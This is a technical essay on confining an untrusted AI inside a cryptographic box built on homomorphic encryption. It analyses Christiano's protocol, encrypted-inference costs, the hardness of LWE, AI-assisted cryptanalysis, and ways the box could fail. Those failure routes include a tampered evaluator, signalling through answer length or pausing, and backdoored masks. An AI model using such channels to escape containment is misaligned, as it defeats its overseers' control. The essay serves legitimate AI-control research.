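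A box can avoid the assumption because its operators decide in advance how long the program will run. They can generate a long enough chain of keys and encrypt each secret key under the next one. Each time the evaluator refreshes a ciphertext, it moves one step along the chain, so no key encrypts itself. The evaluator never receives the last secret key, even in encrypted form, so ordinary security implies that the encryption made under that key looks like an encryption of zeros. Once it is replaced with an encryption of zeros, the second-to-last secret key no longer appears in the evaluator's material either, and the same argument applies to each earlier key in turn.

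A chain of keys takes longer to set up. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, put the evaluation keys for a typical machine-learning task at 10 to 50 gigabytes. If every link in the chain needed a full set, a computation with a thousand refreshes in a row would need 10 to 50 terabytes of keys, and the operators would have to generate all of them on a trusted machine. *Post-Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* notes that a levelled scheme may avoid bootstrapping altogether for a shorter computation of fixed depth. Anyone judging a proposed box needs to know which of these designs it uses, because a single self-encrypted key adds a second unproven assumption to LWE.

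### Christiano's protocol step by step

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano imagined a self-improving AI called Hal that nobody can show to be safe. The operators want Hal to design another AI that passes a formal test of friendliness. Christiano's protocol works as follows.

1. The operators encrypt Hal's code, together with whatever information about the world it needs, and give the ciphertexts to the evaluator.
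2. The evaluator runs Hal under encryption for a fixed time. Hal can write an answer to an output area, which is also encrypted.
3. The operators destroy the encrypted copy of Hal and keep only the encrypted answer.
4. The evaluator applies the output gate to the answer, still under encryption, and obtains one encrypted bit.
5. The key holder decrypts that bit. If it means "fail", everyone stops.
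6. If it means "pass", the evaluator runs the approved AI under encryption, and the key holder decrypts only what the approved AI produces.

Hal no longer exists when the key holder decrypts the first bit, so it can't react to the verdict or adjust its answer. No one reads Hal's own message, because the decrypted text comes from the AI that passed the test. Christiano later added that the method would also suit problems with a unique answer that a program can check. In that case, the key holder decrypts Hal's own answer once it passes the check. Safety then depends entirely on the gate, whose design is a separate problem.

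The protocol relies on the evaluator to compute the verdict correctly, but Jayashankar and colleagues point out that FHE keeps data confidential and doesn't by itself guarantee correct results. In the toy scheme, the pair (0, 1) is a valid encryption of 1, because 1 − 17 × 0 = 1, and anyone can write it down without knowing the key. An intruder who controlled the evaluator could submit this pair in place of the real verdict, and the key holder would then decrypt an answer that had failed the check. The boxed program can't do this itself, since it never handles ciphertexts. But the operators still have to protect the evaluator from tampering, or find a way to check its results, even though it can't read the data it processes.

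### Obfuscation and pausing

Obfuscation could be useful at the end of the protocol, though the box doesn't need it to run the program. The secret key decrypts every ciphertext, including answers that fail the test. Christiano hoped that operators could destroy this key and keep a restricted one that decrypts only legitimate outputs. They might make the restricted key by obfuscating a small program that contains the full key and applies the test before decrypting. The proof by Barak and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it leaves open whether some method works for particular programs. In a later comment, Christiano wrote that credible proposals had since appeared for *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a weaker kind that makes any two programs of the same size and behaviour look alike. He thought this would be the more natural tool, but expected it to be even slower than homomorphic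 encryption.

The fixed circuit keeps the boxed program from signalling by pausing, but only if the operators also fix the length of the run. Systems built for other purposes don't always do this. Jayashankar and colleagues built theirs to protect a customer's questions to a language model, and they treat the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the model generates as public. That is reasonable for protecting the customer's privacy, but a boxed model that could choose when to stop could send a message through the length of its answer. The operators would have to make it generate the same number of tokens every time and pad short answers.

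### From guesses to measurements

In 2010 Christiano guessed that a single processor operation would take about 300 homomorphic operations, and that a program might run "only a couple billion times slower" on dedicated hardware. A commenter added that if the evaluator has to touch every memory location to hide which one the program reads, a program with 500 megabytes of memory could run 500 million times slower for that reason alone. The commenter suggested simulating a neural network instead. Its connections are fixed in advance, so the evaluator needs to combine each neuron only with the neurons that feed into it. Christiano said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually get the slowdown to a factor of about a hundred.

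Andrew Trask, who works on privacy-preserving machine learning, tried something close to this in a 2017 online tutorial. He trained a small neural network whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stayed encrypted while it learned from unencrypted data. He proposed that a human could hold the secret key and choose whether to release the whole AI or only individual predictions.

Current research uses much larger networks. The usual benchmark is Llama-3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. It is small and old compared with the leading models of 2026. The model runs in two stages. In *prefill*, it processes the whole prompt at once, and in *decoding*, it generates an answer one token at a time. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, timed prefill, as did You and colleagues and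 Jayashankar and colleagues. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, focused mainly on decoding and estimated the time per token by adding up the times of separate components.

| Source | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 128-token prompt | One H100 GPU | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | 128-token prompt | One H100 GPU | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | 128-token prompt | Eight H100 GPUs | 25.3 s |
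| Jayashankar and colleagues | Prompt | Several GPUs | 43 s |
| Yu and colleagues | One generated token | GPU | Under 100 s |

All of these systems use CKKS, which can only add, multiply and shift numbers inside a ciphertext, so they approximate functions such as division and exponentials with polynomials. These approximations can be accurate. You et al. obtained internal values with a relative error of about 0.035% after processing the prompt.

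Without encryption, the same work would ideally take about 5 milliseconds. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3-8B takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes from memory per second, so it needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read all the weights once. A 128-token prompt needs about 2 × 8 billion × 128, or 2 × 10¹², operations, which take the chip about 2 milliseconds at its peak speed. The 94.5 seconds that You et al. measured is roughly 20,000 times longer than the ideal unencrypted run.

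The slowdown for decoding is about the same. The unencrypted model has to read all its weights for each new token, which again takes about 5 milliseconds, while the encrypted one takes up to 100 seconds. An answer of a thousand tokens would take 5 seconds without encryption and up to 28 hours with it. The true ratio for a single run is probably somewhat lower, because real programs don't reach the ideal speed. The ratio would be higher for a company serving many customers at once, since a GPU running the unencrypted model can read the weights once and use them for many answers.

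### What a box would add to the bill

These measurements leave out a large part of what a box would have to do. Fan and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Jayashankar and colleagues all encrypt only the user's data and leave the model's weights unencrypted on the server. A box would also have to encrypt the weights, because they are the program that the operators want to hide. If the evaluator held them unencrypted, its physical behaviour could depend on them, and the secrecy argument would no longer apply.

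Encrypting the weights would slow the computation, because multiplying two ciphertexts takes more work than multiplying a ciphertext by a known number. It would also need a great deal of memory. In the bootstrapping benchmark that You and colleagues use, a full ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, and the computer stores each coefficient as 47 remainders. At four bytes per remainder, a ciphertext takes up about 25 megabytes and holds 32,768 numbers. That is about 750 bytes per number, compared with two bytes in an ordinary model. The encrypted weights of Llama-3-8B would therefore take up 6 terabytes, even if the evaluator could pack them perfectly.

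Practical layouts are less compact. Jayashankar and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B would need 112 terabytes even with unencrypted weights, and they reduced this about a hundredfold by exploiting a symmetry in how CKKS encodes unencrypted numbers. The method probably wouldn't work on encrypted weights, because a secure ciphertext has no visible pattern to compress.

The box would also have to choose each token under encryption. In ordinary private inference, the user can decrypt the model's output, pick the next token and send it back. Nobody may do this for a boxed program, so the evaluator would have to compare the scores of more than a hundred thousand possible tokens and look up the chosen one while the scores and tokens stay encrypted. Comparisons are awkward in a scheme that can only add and multiply.

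Homomorphic encryption would make some models lose more efficiency than others. Many large language models save computation by splitting their weights into groups, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. The choice of experts would be encrypted, so the evaluator would have to run them all.

### Faster hardware and better software

Special-purpose chips could help, though the evidence suggests only a modest gain. Jayashankar and colleagues compared their GPU system with three research designs for FHE chips. Its speed matched that of CraterLake and came within a factor of 2.3 of ARK and 4.4 of Cinnamon, which uses several chips. If the factor of 4.4 applied to the Llama example, a 20,000-fold slowdown would fall to about 4,500-fold. Jayashankar and colleagues consider such chips impractical for widespread production at present because they need the most advanced manufacturing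 and are expensive to make.

Adding GPUs also has limits. You et al. found that eight GPUs processed the Llama prompt less than four times as fast as one. This is partly because some bootstrapping steps can't start until earlier ones finish.

Software has improved faster. On a single A100 GPU, the same researchers ran BERT-Base, an older and much smaller language model, in 24.6 seconds, compared with 602 seconds for THOR, a system published in 2025. Bootstrapping now takes a few milliseconds. Jayashankar and colleagues reported the first GPU time below ten milliseconds, at 7.5, and *TUTTI* (2026) claims less than 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. With gains this large still appearing, it would be unwise to assume that today's slowdown is permanent.

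### Checking a pessimistic estimate

In a 2024 LessWrong post, a critic of cryptographic boxing put the overhead of FHE at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. The Llama measurements fall inside this range, and encrypting the weights would probably push them towards the upper end. But the critic also gives a time of 9 seconds for multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers, against nanoseconds for plain ones. That ratio is in the billions, far outside the range. Timing a single multiplication can be misleading, though, because a scheme such as CKKS processes thousands of numbers with each operation.

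The same post estimates that the running time, including bootstrapping, grows as λ⁴ · 2ᴸ, where λ is the security parameter and L is the circuit depth. The exponential factor can't be right, because bootstrapping reduces the noise in an amount of time that doesn't depend on how much computation came before. The total running time is therefore at most the number of gates multiplied by some polynomial in λ, as the standard definition of efficient FHE requires. The exponential factor resembles the growth of the modulus when the noise isn't controlled.

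The measurements also contradict the formula. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and each involves at least ten multiplications in a row, so L is at least 320. The factor 2³²⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁶, and no computer could ever perform that many operations. Yet Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers in 366.4 seconds, or about 11.5 seconds per layer. A thirty-third layer should add about 11.5 seconds, whereas the formula implies it would multiply the total time by at least a thousand.

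The computation that encryption adds grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. This is much better than the critic feared, but the overhead is still large. Christiano imagined giving Hal "a couple of hours to run". With a 20,000-fold slowdown, two hours of computation would take about four and a half years on the same hardware, not counting the extra time needed for encrypted weights.

The critic was considering a more ambitious box, in which the operators also encrypt the AI's training. Training a large model takes far more computation than answering a question with it, and the post argues that competing companies wouldn't accept even a tenfold increase in the cost of training. Operators could avoid most of the extra cost by training the model unencrypted and encrypting it afterwards. But training involves running the model repeatedly, so the untrusted program would already have run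 outside the box for months before they encrypted it.

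## Deciding how far to trust the hardness assumption

A box built on homomorphic encryption is safe only if LWE is hard. Nobody has proved that it is, and the claim is much stronger than P ≠ NP. Anyone judging such a box has to rely on weaker evidence, mainly the record of attempts by people, and recently by AI systems, to break similar schemes.

### Why secure FHE implies P ≠ NP

If P = NP, a computer could solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time, and no FHE scheme would be secure.

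Suppose an outsider has a ciphertext and wants to know whether it contains the dangerous program *p* or the harmless *p₀*. She can ask whether some key and some choice of random numbers encrypt *p* to this ciphertext. This question is in NP, because a proposed key and random numbers can be checked by running the encryption, so she can answer it quickly if P = NP. The answer is yes if the ciphertext contains *p*, but if it contains *p₀*, the answer is no for nearly every choice of *p*, because there are far fewer keys than programs. A one-time pad would withstand this test, because the answer would always be yes.

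She could also recover the key by asking whether any key that fits the ciphertext starts with 0, fixing the first bit accordingly, and repeating this for each remaining bit. A 256-bit key would take 256 questions.

If P = NP, the proof that the box is secure would fail. A real box might still hold, because an algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use. *Homomorphic encryption*, a mathematical survey of the field, therefore treats P ≠ NP as the minimum assumption for computational hardness.

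### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

A proof of P ≠ NP would show that no fast algorithm solves *every* instance of certain problems. Encryption needs a stronger guarantee, because the operators generate their keys at random, so nearly every random instance has to be hard.

A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on most inputs. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm solves this problem for all networks. But if a coin toss decides whether to link each pair of points in a 50-point network, the network will contain, on average, about 3,600 groups of four points that all link to one another. Any one of these groups makes three colours too few, so a fast algorithm can give the right answer for almost all random networks of this kind by searching for such a group.

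In 1995, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what mathematicians could prove at the time. Mathematicians still don't know which of the five we live in.

| World | What is true there | What it means for an encrypted box |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or close enough in practice | Every cipher with short keys fails |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but random instances are easy | Every cipher with short keys fails |
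| Pessiland | Random instances can be hard, but nobody can generate them together with their solutions | Every cipher with short keys fails |
| Minicrypt | Ciphers with short shared keys work, but public-key encryption is impossible | Operators can store a program in encrypted form, but FHE is impossible |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption works | FHE may be possible |

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only the strict form of Algorithmica. The box would fail in Minicrypt, where public-key encryption doesn't exist. Its operators don't need a public key, but the box relies on FHE, and any secret-key FHE scheme can be turned into a public-key scheme. The operators publish a long list of encrypted random bits along with the value of each bit. To encrypt a 1, anyone can pick a random selection of entries whose bits XOR to 1 and add up their ciphertexts. The sum is too short to record which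 entries went into it, so only the key holder can read the result.

LWE has an advantage over most problems in cryptography because its random instances are hard if the worst instances of a lattice problem are hard for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problem is to find approximately shortest vectors in it. Oded Regev, who introduced LWE, proved that an algorithm for random LWE instances would yield a quantum algorithm that solves this problem for every lattice.

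However, as far as anyone knows, the hardness of that lattice problem doesn't follow from P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson explained why in the comments on his blog post *That IACR preprint* (2024). Finding a vector within a constant factor of the shortest is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. With a factor of √*n* in *n* dimensions, the problem is almost certainly not NP-hard. With some exponential factors, a well-known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Cryptography uses polynomial factors between these two cases, where the problem looks hard but has no such link to the rest of NP.

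### A limit on what proofs can achieve

*Limits of provable security for homomorphic encryption* (Bogdanov and Lee, 2013) shows that the usual kind of proof is very unlikely to establish the security of any FHE scheme, even a new one, assuming only that NP-hard problems are hard.

The usual security proof is a *reduction*, a procedure that solves some problem X with the help of any attacker who can break the scheme. If X is hard, no efficient attacker exists. Bogdanov and Lee studied public-key schemes that encrypt single bits and allow compact evaluation of a sufficiently "sensitive" collection of functions. Parities, the XORs of many bits, are sensitive enough, so the condition covers schemes much weaker than FHE. Bogdanov and Lee proved that if a reduction bases the security of such a scheme on X, then X belongs to the complexity class AM ∩ coAM, and also to the class statistical zero-knowledge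 if the reduction consults the attacker only a constant number of times.

For a problem in AM ∩ coAM, an all-powerful prover can convince a sceptical checker of the right answer in one short exchange, whether that answer is yes or no. This is probably impossible for NP-hard problems. For example, a valid colouring proves that three colours are enough for a network, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every network that needs more. If an NP-hard problem were in AM ∩ coAM, a hierarchy of complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct would collapse.

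The theorem doesn't expose any weakness in LWE. The lattice problems behind LWE are already in AM ∩ coAM for factors of about √*n* and above, so the theorem permits Regev's reduction. It also doesn't rule out proofs that work without using the attacker as a subroutine. Designing the box to withhold the public key probably doesn't help, because the conversion from secret-key to public-key FHE is itself a reduction. FHE would therefore still rest on a separate assumption even if P ≠ NP were proved.

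### What "128 bits of security" measures

The toy scheme from the previous section shows how an attack on LWE works. Its two ciphertexts were (40, 79) and (25, 20), modulo 101, and the key was 17. An attacker who doesn't know the key can multiply the first ciphertext by 5 and the second by −8, then add the results. The first entries cancel, because 5 × 40 − 8 × 25 = 0, and this removes the key. The second entries give 5 × 79 − 8 × 20 = 235, or 33 modulo 101, which equals the same combination of the noise, 5 × 5 − 8 × (−1). Since 33 is odd and 8 times any integer is even, the first ciphertext must contain a 1.

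The trick works because 5 and 8 are small. Larger multipliers would have pushed the noise past 50, where it wraps around and its parity means nothing. In a real scheme, each mask is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the attacker needs small multipliers that cancel all of them at once. The lists of multipliers that cancel form a lattice, so she is looking for a short vector in that lattice.

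The best known attacks search for short vectors in blocks of β dimensions, which by a common estimate takes 2^(0.292β) operations. A scheme has *b bits of security* if the best known attack on it takes about 2ᵇ operations, so by this estimate 128 bits corresponds to a block size of about 440.

FHE needs larger parameters than ordinary encryption. Its modulus must be far larger than the noise to leave room for computation, but that room also lets an attack succeed with larger multipliers, so designers raise the dimension to compensate. For 128 bits of security, a standard that researchers and companies drew up in 2018 allows a modulus of up to 438 bits in dimension 16,384 and 881 bits in dimension 32,768.

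These figures describe known attacks, not the likelihood that someone will find a better one. If someone reduced the constant from 0.292 to 0.25, a 128-bit scheme would drop to about 110 bits, and larger parameters would restore the lost security. But if someone found a polynomial-time attack, no practical increase in parameter size might be enough.

### Schemes that fell

New public-key schemes fail quite often. SIKE, which was based on a 2011 design, reached the fourth round of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to find encryption that quantum computers can't break. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it with an attack that used a theorem from 1997 and took about an hour to run on an ordinary computer.

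HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years in a later NIST competition. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best attack on it after about 60 hours. The model found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the estimated work needed to recover the key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. According to The Hacker News (2026), the HAWK team confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size an attacker needs, and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reported that a separate team had attacked HAWK with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, using a different mathematical method.

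Neither break affected LWE. SIKE did not use lattices, and HAWK rests on the problem of recognising when two lattices are the same up to rotation. But both breaks bear on how much reassurance to take from years without an attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote the July passage that Willison posted, pointed out on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known techniques more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key encryption to be certain that no good attacks remain, and he counts lattices among the newer and less certain ones. His optimism about the timing also depended on AI not undermining all the hard problems at once and on our not living in Minicrypt.

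The same model made less progress against AES, the standard cipher for data that two parties encrypt with a shared key. It made the best attack on a version with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10 run 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Against 13 of the 24 rounds of a lighter cipher called LEA, it turned an attack requiring 2⁸⁶ operations into one that takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Green expects shared-key ciphers to resist attack better than public-key schemes because their designers can make them messy, while public-key schemes need a tidy mathematical structure. FHE needs even more structure, since anyone must be able to compute on its ciphertexts.

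### Attacks on LWE and its relatives

Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, summed up the evidence that lattice problems are hard as decades of unsuccessful classical attacks and much less research into quantum attacks. He was responding to Chen (2024), who had claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* that April to have a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE whenever the modulus is large enough compared with the noise. Aaronson called it a serious effort by a serious researcher, and the experts he consulted could not at first say whether it was right. Someone found a bug just over a week after the preprint appeared, and Chen withdrew the claim.

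If the algorithm had been correct, it would have threatened FHE before ordinary lattice encryption. One commenter on Aaronson's post said the algorithm needs a modulus of at least about *r*⁴*m*², where *r* is the size of the noise and *m* is the number of LWE equations the attacker uses. For the FHE parameters with an 881-bit modulus, that minimum is about 2⁵⁶, so the modulus exceeds it by more than 800 bits. ML-KEM, NIST's main standard for post-quantum encryption, has a modulus of only 3,329, which is too small for the algorithm. Another commenter objected that FHE would still resist classical computers, and that no quantum computer could yet run the attack. That would be a reasonable defence of most uses of FHE, but the physical argument for the box depends on a problem that is hard for quantum computers too.

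Other claims have failed similarly. In 2016, Lior Eldar and Peter Shor announced a quantum algorithm for a related lattice problem, and Regev found the mistake within about a day. In May 2026, a paper claimed to break ML-KEM and several other schemes, but *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) reported that two experts had found fatal flaws. One of them noticed that the attack computes a quantity that doesn't depend on the secret key. In August, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected to lattices. fprox's *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* links to a refutation in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

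Two results from the autumn of 2026 look more durable. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the puzzle's size. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that the new algorithm isn't polynomial, so it doesn't settle P versus NP. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, and Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, agreed to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams. Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, but hundreds of papers had relied on it.

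On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some versions of *Ring-LWE* and *Module-LWE*, variants of LWE with extra algebraic structure that makes them faster. A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the smallest version of ML-KEM, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". CIRG also mentions recent classical attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's result and run in slightly less than exponential time.

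The November attack matters more for FHE than the amount of computation it needs against ML-KEM suggests. Before it, designers could reasonably ignore the structure. The team behind Kyber, which became ML-KEM, estimated security as if for plain LWE because the best known attacks didn't use the structure, according to a passage from the team quoted in The cr.yp.to blog (2026). The new attack does use it, and its running time is *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the degree of each structured component. ML-KEM keeps *n* at 256 and gains security by adding components, whereas FHE schemes such as CKKS use a single component whose degree runs to tens of thousands. Doubling *n* from 32,768 to 65,536 at a fixed modulus roughly doubles the bits of security against the older attacks, but adds only about 14 per cent against an attack of the new type.

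CIRG's cost estimate covers NIST's standards, not FHE, so it doesn't show that FHE is in immediate danger, but CIRG does expect the attack to improve. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) adds that human mathematicians hadn't yet checked the proofs independently. Lean confirms that the proofs match the formal statements, but only AI models had compared those statements with the papers.

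Anthropic reported no improved attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured lattices, the kind plain LWE relies on, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said its confidence had fallen in structured lattices and risen in unstructured ones. A cautious designer might therefore build the box on plain LWE, for which FHE schemes have existed since 2011. Plain LWE is less efficient, though, because it lacks the structure that CKKS uses to save space. In the CKKS example from the previous section, each encrypted number takes up about 750 bytes. With plain LWE at the same dimension and modulus, the simplest layout uses a whole mask for every number, which takes about 12 megabytes. The encrypted weights of Llama-3-8B would grow from 6 terabytes to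 about 100 petabytes. Better layouts could reduce this.

### Who could use a break

The boxed program can't exploit a break in the encryption, since it never handles its own ciphertexts. An outsider would have to do it, and cryptanalysis has become cheaper. The HAWK and AES attacks each cost about $100,000 in model usage, and the person who supervised the HAWK work was not an expert in lattice cryptography. A company or criminal group that stole a ciphertext could afford to try a similar attack.

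Outsiders who recorded the ciphertext earlier could also decrypt it if the scheme is later broken. Martin reports that officials already worry about this with ordinary secrets, some of which could still do damage if exposed in ten years. CIRG recommends systems that let their owners replace a weakened scheme quickly, but replacing the scheme wouldn't protect a copy already taken.

The designer of the encryption could plant a weakness even if LWE is hard. The toy attack depended on finding the multipliers 5 and −8. A designer can choose masks for which he already knows small multipliers that cancel them. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1990s, and use it for legitimate purposes. These masks are statistically almost identical to random ones, so testing the numbers would not reveal the weakness. Anthropic hopes that AI will be crucial in designing future cryptographic schemes.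 If an AI helped to write the code for a box, the operators would need to check how that code generates its random numbers, particularly if the AI was connected in any way to the one they meant to confine.

### Betting on the assumption

Commenters on Christiano's post tried to estimate the risk in 2010. One argued that confidence in secure homomorphic encryption should be lower than confidence in P ≠ NP, since the existence of such encryption implies P ≠ NP. Another agreed that it should be significantly lower and offered to take a bet at odds of about 100 to 1, while admitting to being bad at reasoning about small probabilities. This commenter didn't say which side of the bet they wanted, but staking 100 to win 1 on the encryption being secure would imply about a 1 per cent chance of failure. The first commenter put the chance that provably secure homomorphic encryption exists, assuming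 P ≠ NP, at around 75 per cent.

The two numbers may not describe the same thing. A third participant warned that "provable security" is a counterintuitive technical term that normally refers to a reduction from an unproven assumption. Both bets also concerned whether any secure scheme exists, whereas a box relies on one scheme with one set of parameters, which is more likely to fail. When SIKE was broken, nobody had to become much less confident that secure public-key encryption exists, but anyone who had used SIKE lost everything it protected.

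In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano argues that a proven quarantine will work "unless my computational assumptions are incorrect". On this view, the designer has to be right about the mathematics rather than outwit the AI.

Another commenter asked bluntly whether, if an unfriendly AI got loose and took over the world, it would be any consolation to learn that people had been wrong about lattices. Christiano's argument holds if the assumption is true, but doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true. The evidence for LWE is that capable people, and now capable AI systems, have looked for attacks and failed. A superintelligence outside the box would be a better codebreaker than any of them, so their failure is weaker evidence about what it could find. Cryptographers can usually live with this uncertainty because they can try again, as the HAWK team can with a new design,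 but the operators of a box might not get another try.

They could hedge by combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, as CIRG recommends for ordinary encryption. A box could run one FHE scheme inside another, so an outsider would have to break both. But the slowdowns multiply. If each layer made the program 20,000 times slower, two hours of computation would take about 90,000 years. There are also few options for the second layer, because nearly all practical FHE schemes rest on lattices, and an attack on one could well carry over to another.

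## Trying to remove the assumption on a single machine

The operators cannot avoid relying on LWE by running the boxed program under a one-time pad. No codebreaker can defeat a pad, but only some computations can be done under one, and these are not enough to run a program.

### XOR works and AND doesn't

Suppose the operators encrypt the bits *x* and *y* with the key bits *a* and *b*. The evaluator holds x ⊕ a and y ⊕ b. If it XORs them, it gets

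(x ⊕ a) ⊕ (y ⊕ b) = (x ⊕ y) ⊕ (a ⊕ b),

which is a one-time-pad encryption of x ⊕ y under the key a ⊕ b. The key holder can work out the new key from the old ones without knowing *x* or *y*. For a NOT, the evaluator flips the ciphertext bit and the key stays the same. This doesn't weaken the secrecy, because the evaluator only handles the original ciphertexts and whatever it computes from them.

For single bits, AND is the same as multiplication, so the evaluator might try multiplying the ciphertexts:

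(x ⊕ a)(y ⊕ b) = xy ⊕ xb ⊕ ay ⊕ ab.

The first term is the answer, so the key holder would have to remove the other three. She knows *ab*, but *xb* and *ay* depend on the secret bits. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0. If *x* and *y* are both 1, the evaluator gets 0 × 1 = 0, but the right answer is 1. If *x* and *y* are both 0, it gets 1 × 0 = 0, and the right answer is 0. The key holder receives the same ciphertext under the same key in both cases, so no decryption rule can be right both times.

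XOR and NOT are not enough to run a program. In a circuit built only from them, flipping an input bit either always flips a given output bit or never does, whatever the other inputs are. The circuit can't select between two branches, because that requires an AND.

A cleverer way of updating the key and the ciphertext doesn't help. In Terrisse's *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* (2024), one party applies any function K to the key and another applies any function C to the ciphertext. They succeed in computing F if

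K(k) ⊕ C(k ⊕ p) = F(p) for every key k and message p.

Terrisse's program tried every K and C for each function of two bits, and the only functions it found were those that XOR can build. He guessed that longer messages wouldn't change this, and a short calculation shows that he was right. Setting k = 0 gives C(p) = F(p) ⊕ K(0), and setting p = 0 gives K(k) = F(0) ⊕ C(k). Substituting both into the condition leaves

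F(k ⊕ p) = F(k) ⊕ F(p) ⊕ F(0).

Only functions built from XOR and NOT satisfy this. For AND, k = 10 and p = 01 give 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

### Fetching one item from a database

The calculation assumes that the ciphertext is as long as the message and that decryption is a single XOR. A more elaborate scheme might avoid the problem, so a general impossibility result needs a different argument. That argument comes from *private information retrieval*, the problem of fetching one item from a database without revealing which one.

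A server holds N bits, and a user wants bit number *i* without revealing *i*. She can download the whole database, which tells the server nothing about *i*. In 1995, Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich, Eyal Kushilevitz and Madhu Sudan proved that a user and a single server must exchange at least N bits if her privacy has to hold against unlimited computing power.

For one question and one answer, the proof is by counting. Suppose the database has four bits and the server answers with three. There are sixteen possible databases but only eight possible answers, so for any question, at least two databases must produce the same answer. They differ in some bit, say the second. Because the question reveals nothing about *i*, a user who wants the second bit might have sent this same question. She would get the same answer from both databases and be wrong about one of them. A correct answer therefore needs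 at least N bits, however long the question is.

*Code-Based Single-Server Private Information Retrieval* (2024) describes the usual way to avoid the assumption: store the database on several servers and assume that not too many of them collude. *On the Capacity of Single-Server Multi-Message Private Information Retrieval with Side Information* (2018) describes another way, for a user who already has some of the records and hasn't told the server which.

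### Why compact FHE can't be perfectly secret

Homomorphic encryption would let the user get around the theorem. *Intuitive Understanding of Quantum Computation and Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2020) explains a method in which she encrypts a list of N bits, with a 1 at position *i* and 0 everywhere else. The server multiplies each ciphertext by the matching database entry and adds the results, which gives an encryption of the item she wants.

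This method still sends N ciphertexts to the server. With FHE, the user can encrypt the number *i* itself, which has only 30 bits for a database of a billion entries. The server runs a lookup circuit on the encrypted number and returns one ciphertext. If the scheme is compact, the size of that ciphertext doesn't depend on the size of the database, so for a large enough database the answer is shorter than N bits. This would contradict the theorem if the scheme were also perfectly secret, so a compact FHE scheme can't be perfectly secret.

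The one-time pad is no exception, even though it allows additions. A user could encrypt her list of N bits with a pad, and the server could XOR the ciphertexts at the positions where the database contains a 1. But to decrypt the result, she would have to XOR the key bits at the same positions, so she would already need to know the database.

A better scheme couldn't remove the hardness assumption either. *Finding Collisions in Interactive Protocols* (2021) recounts a result by Beimel, Ishai, Kushilevitz and Malkin that any single-server retrieval protocol exchanging at most N/2 bits can be turned into a bit commitment scheme that hides the bit even from a computationally unlimited adversary. Without a hardness assumption, no commitment scheme can both hide the bit and stop its sender from changing it, so any such retrieval protocol must rely on one too.

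### What a box could do without compactness

Without compactness, perfect secrecy is easy to achieve but useless, because the evaluator can return the program encrypted with its one-time pad and leave the key holder to decrypt and run it.

However, the theorem doesn't cover the box. In the retrieval argument, the key holder doesn't know which database the server used, and so doesn't know which function it computed. But a box runs one interpreter for a fixed number of steps, and its operators know the circuit in advance.

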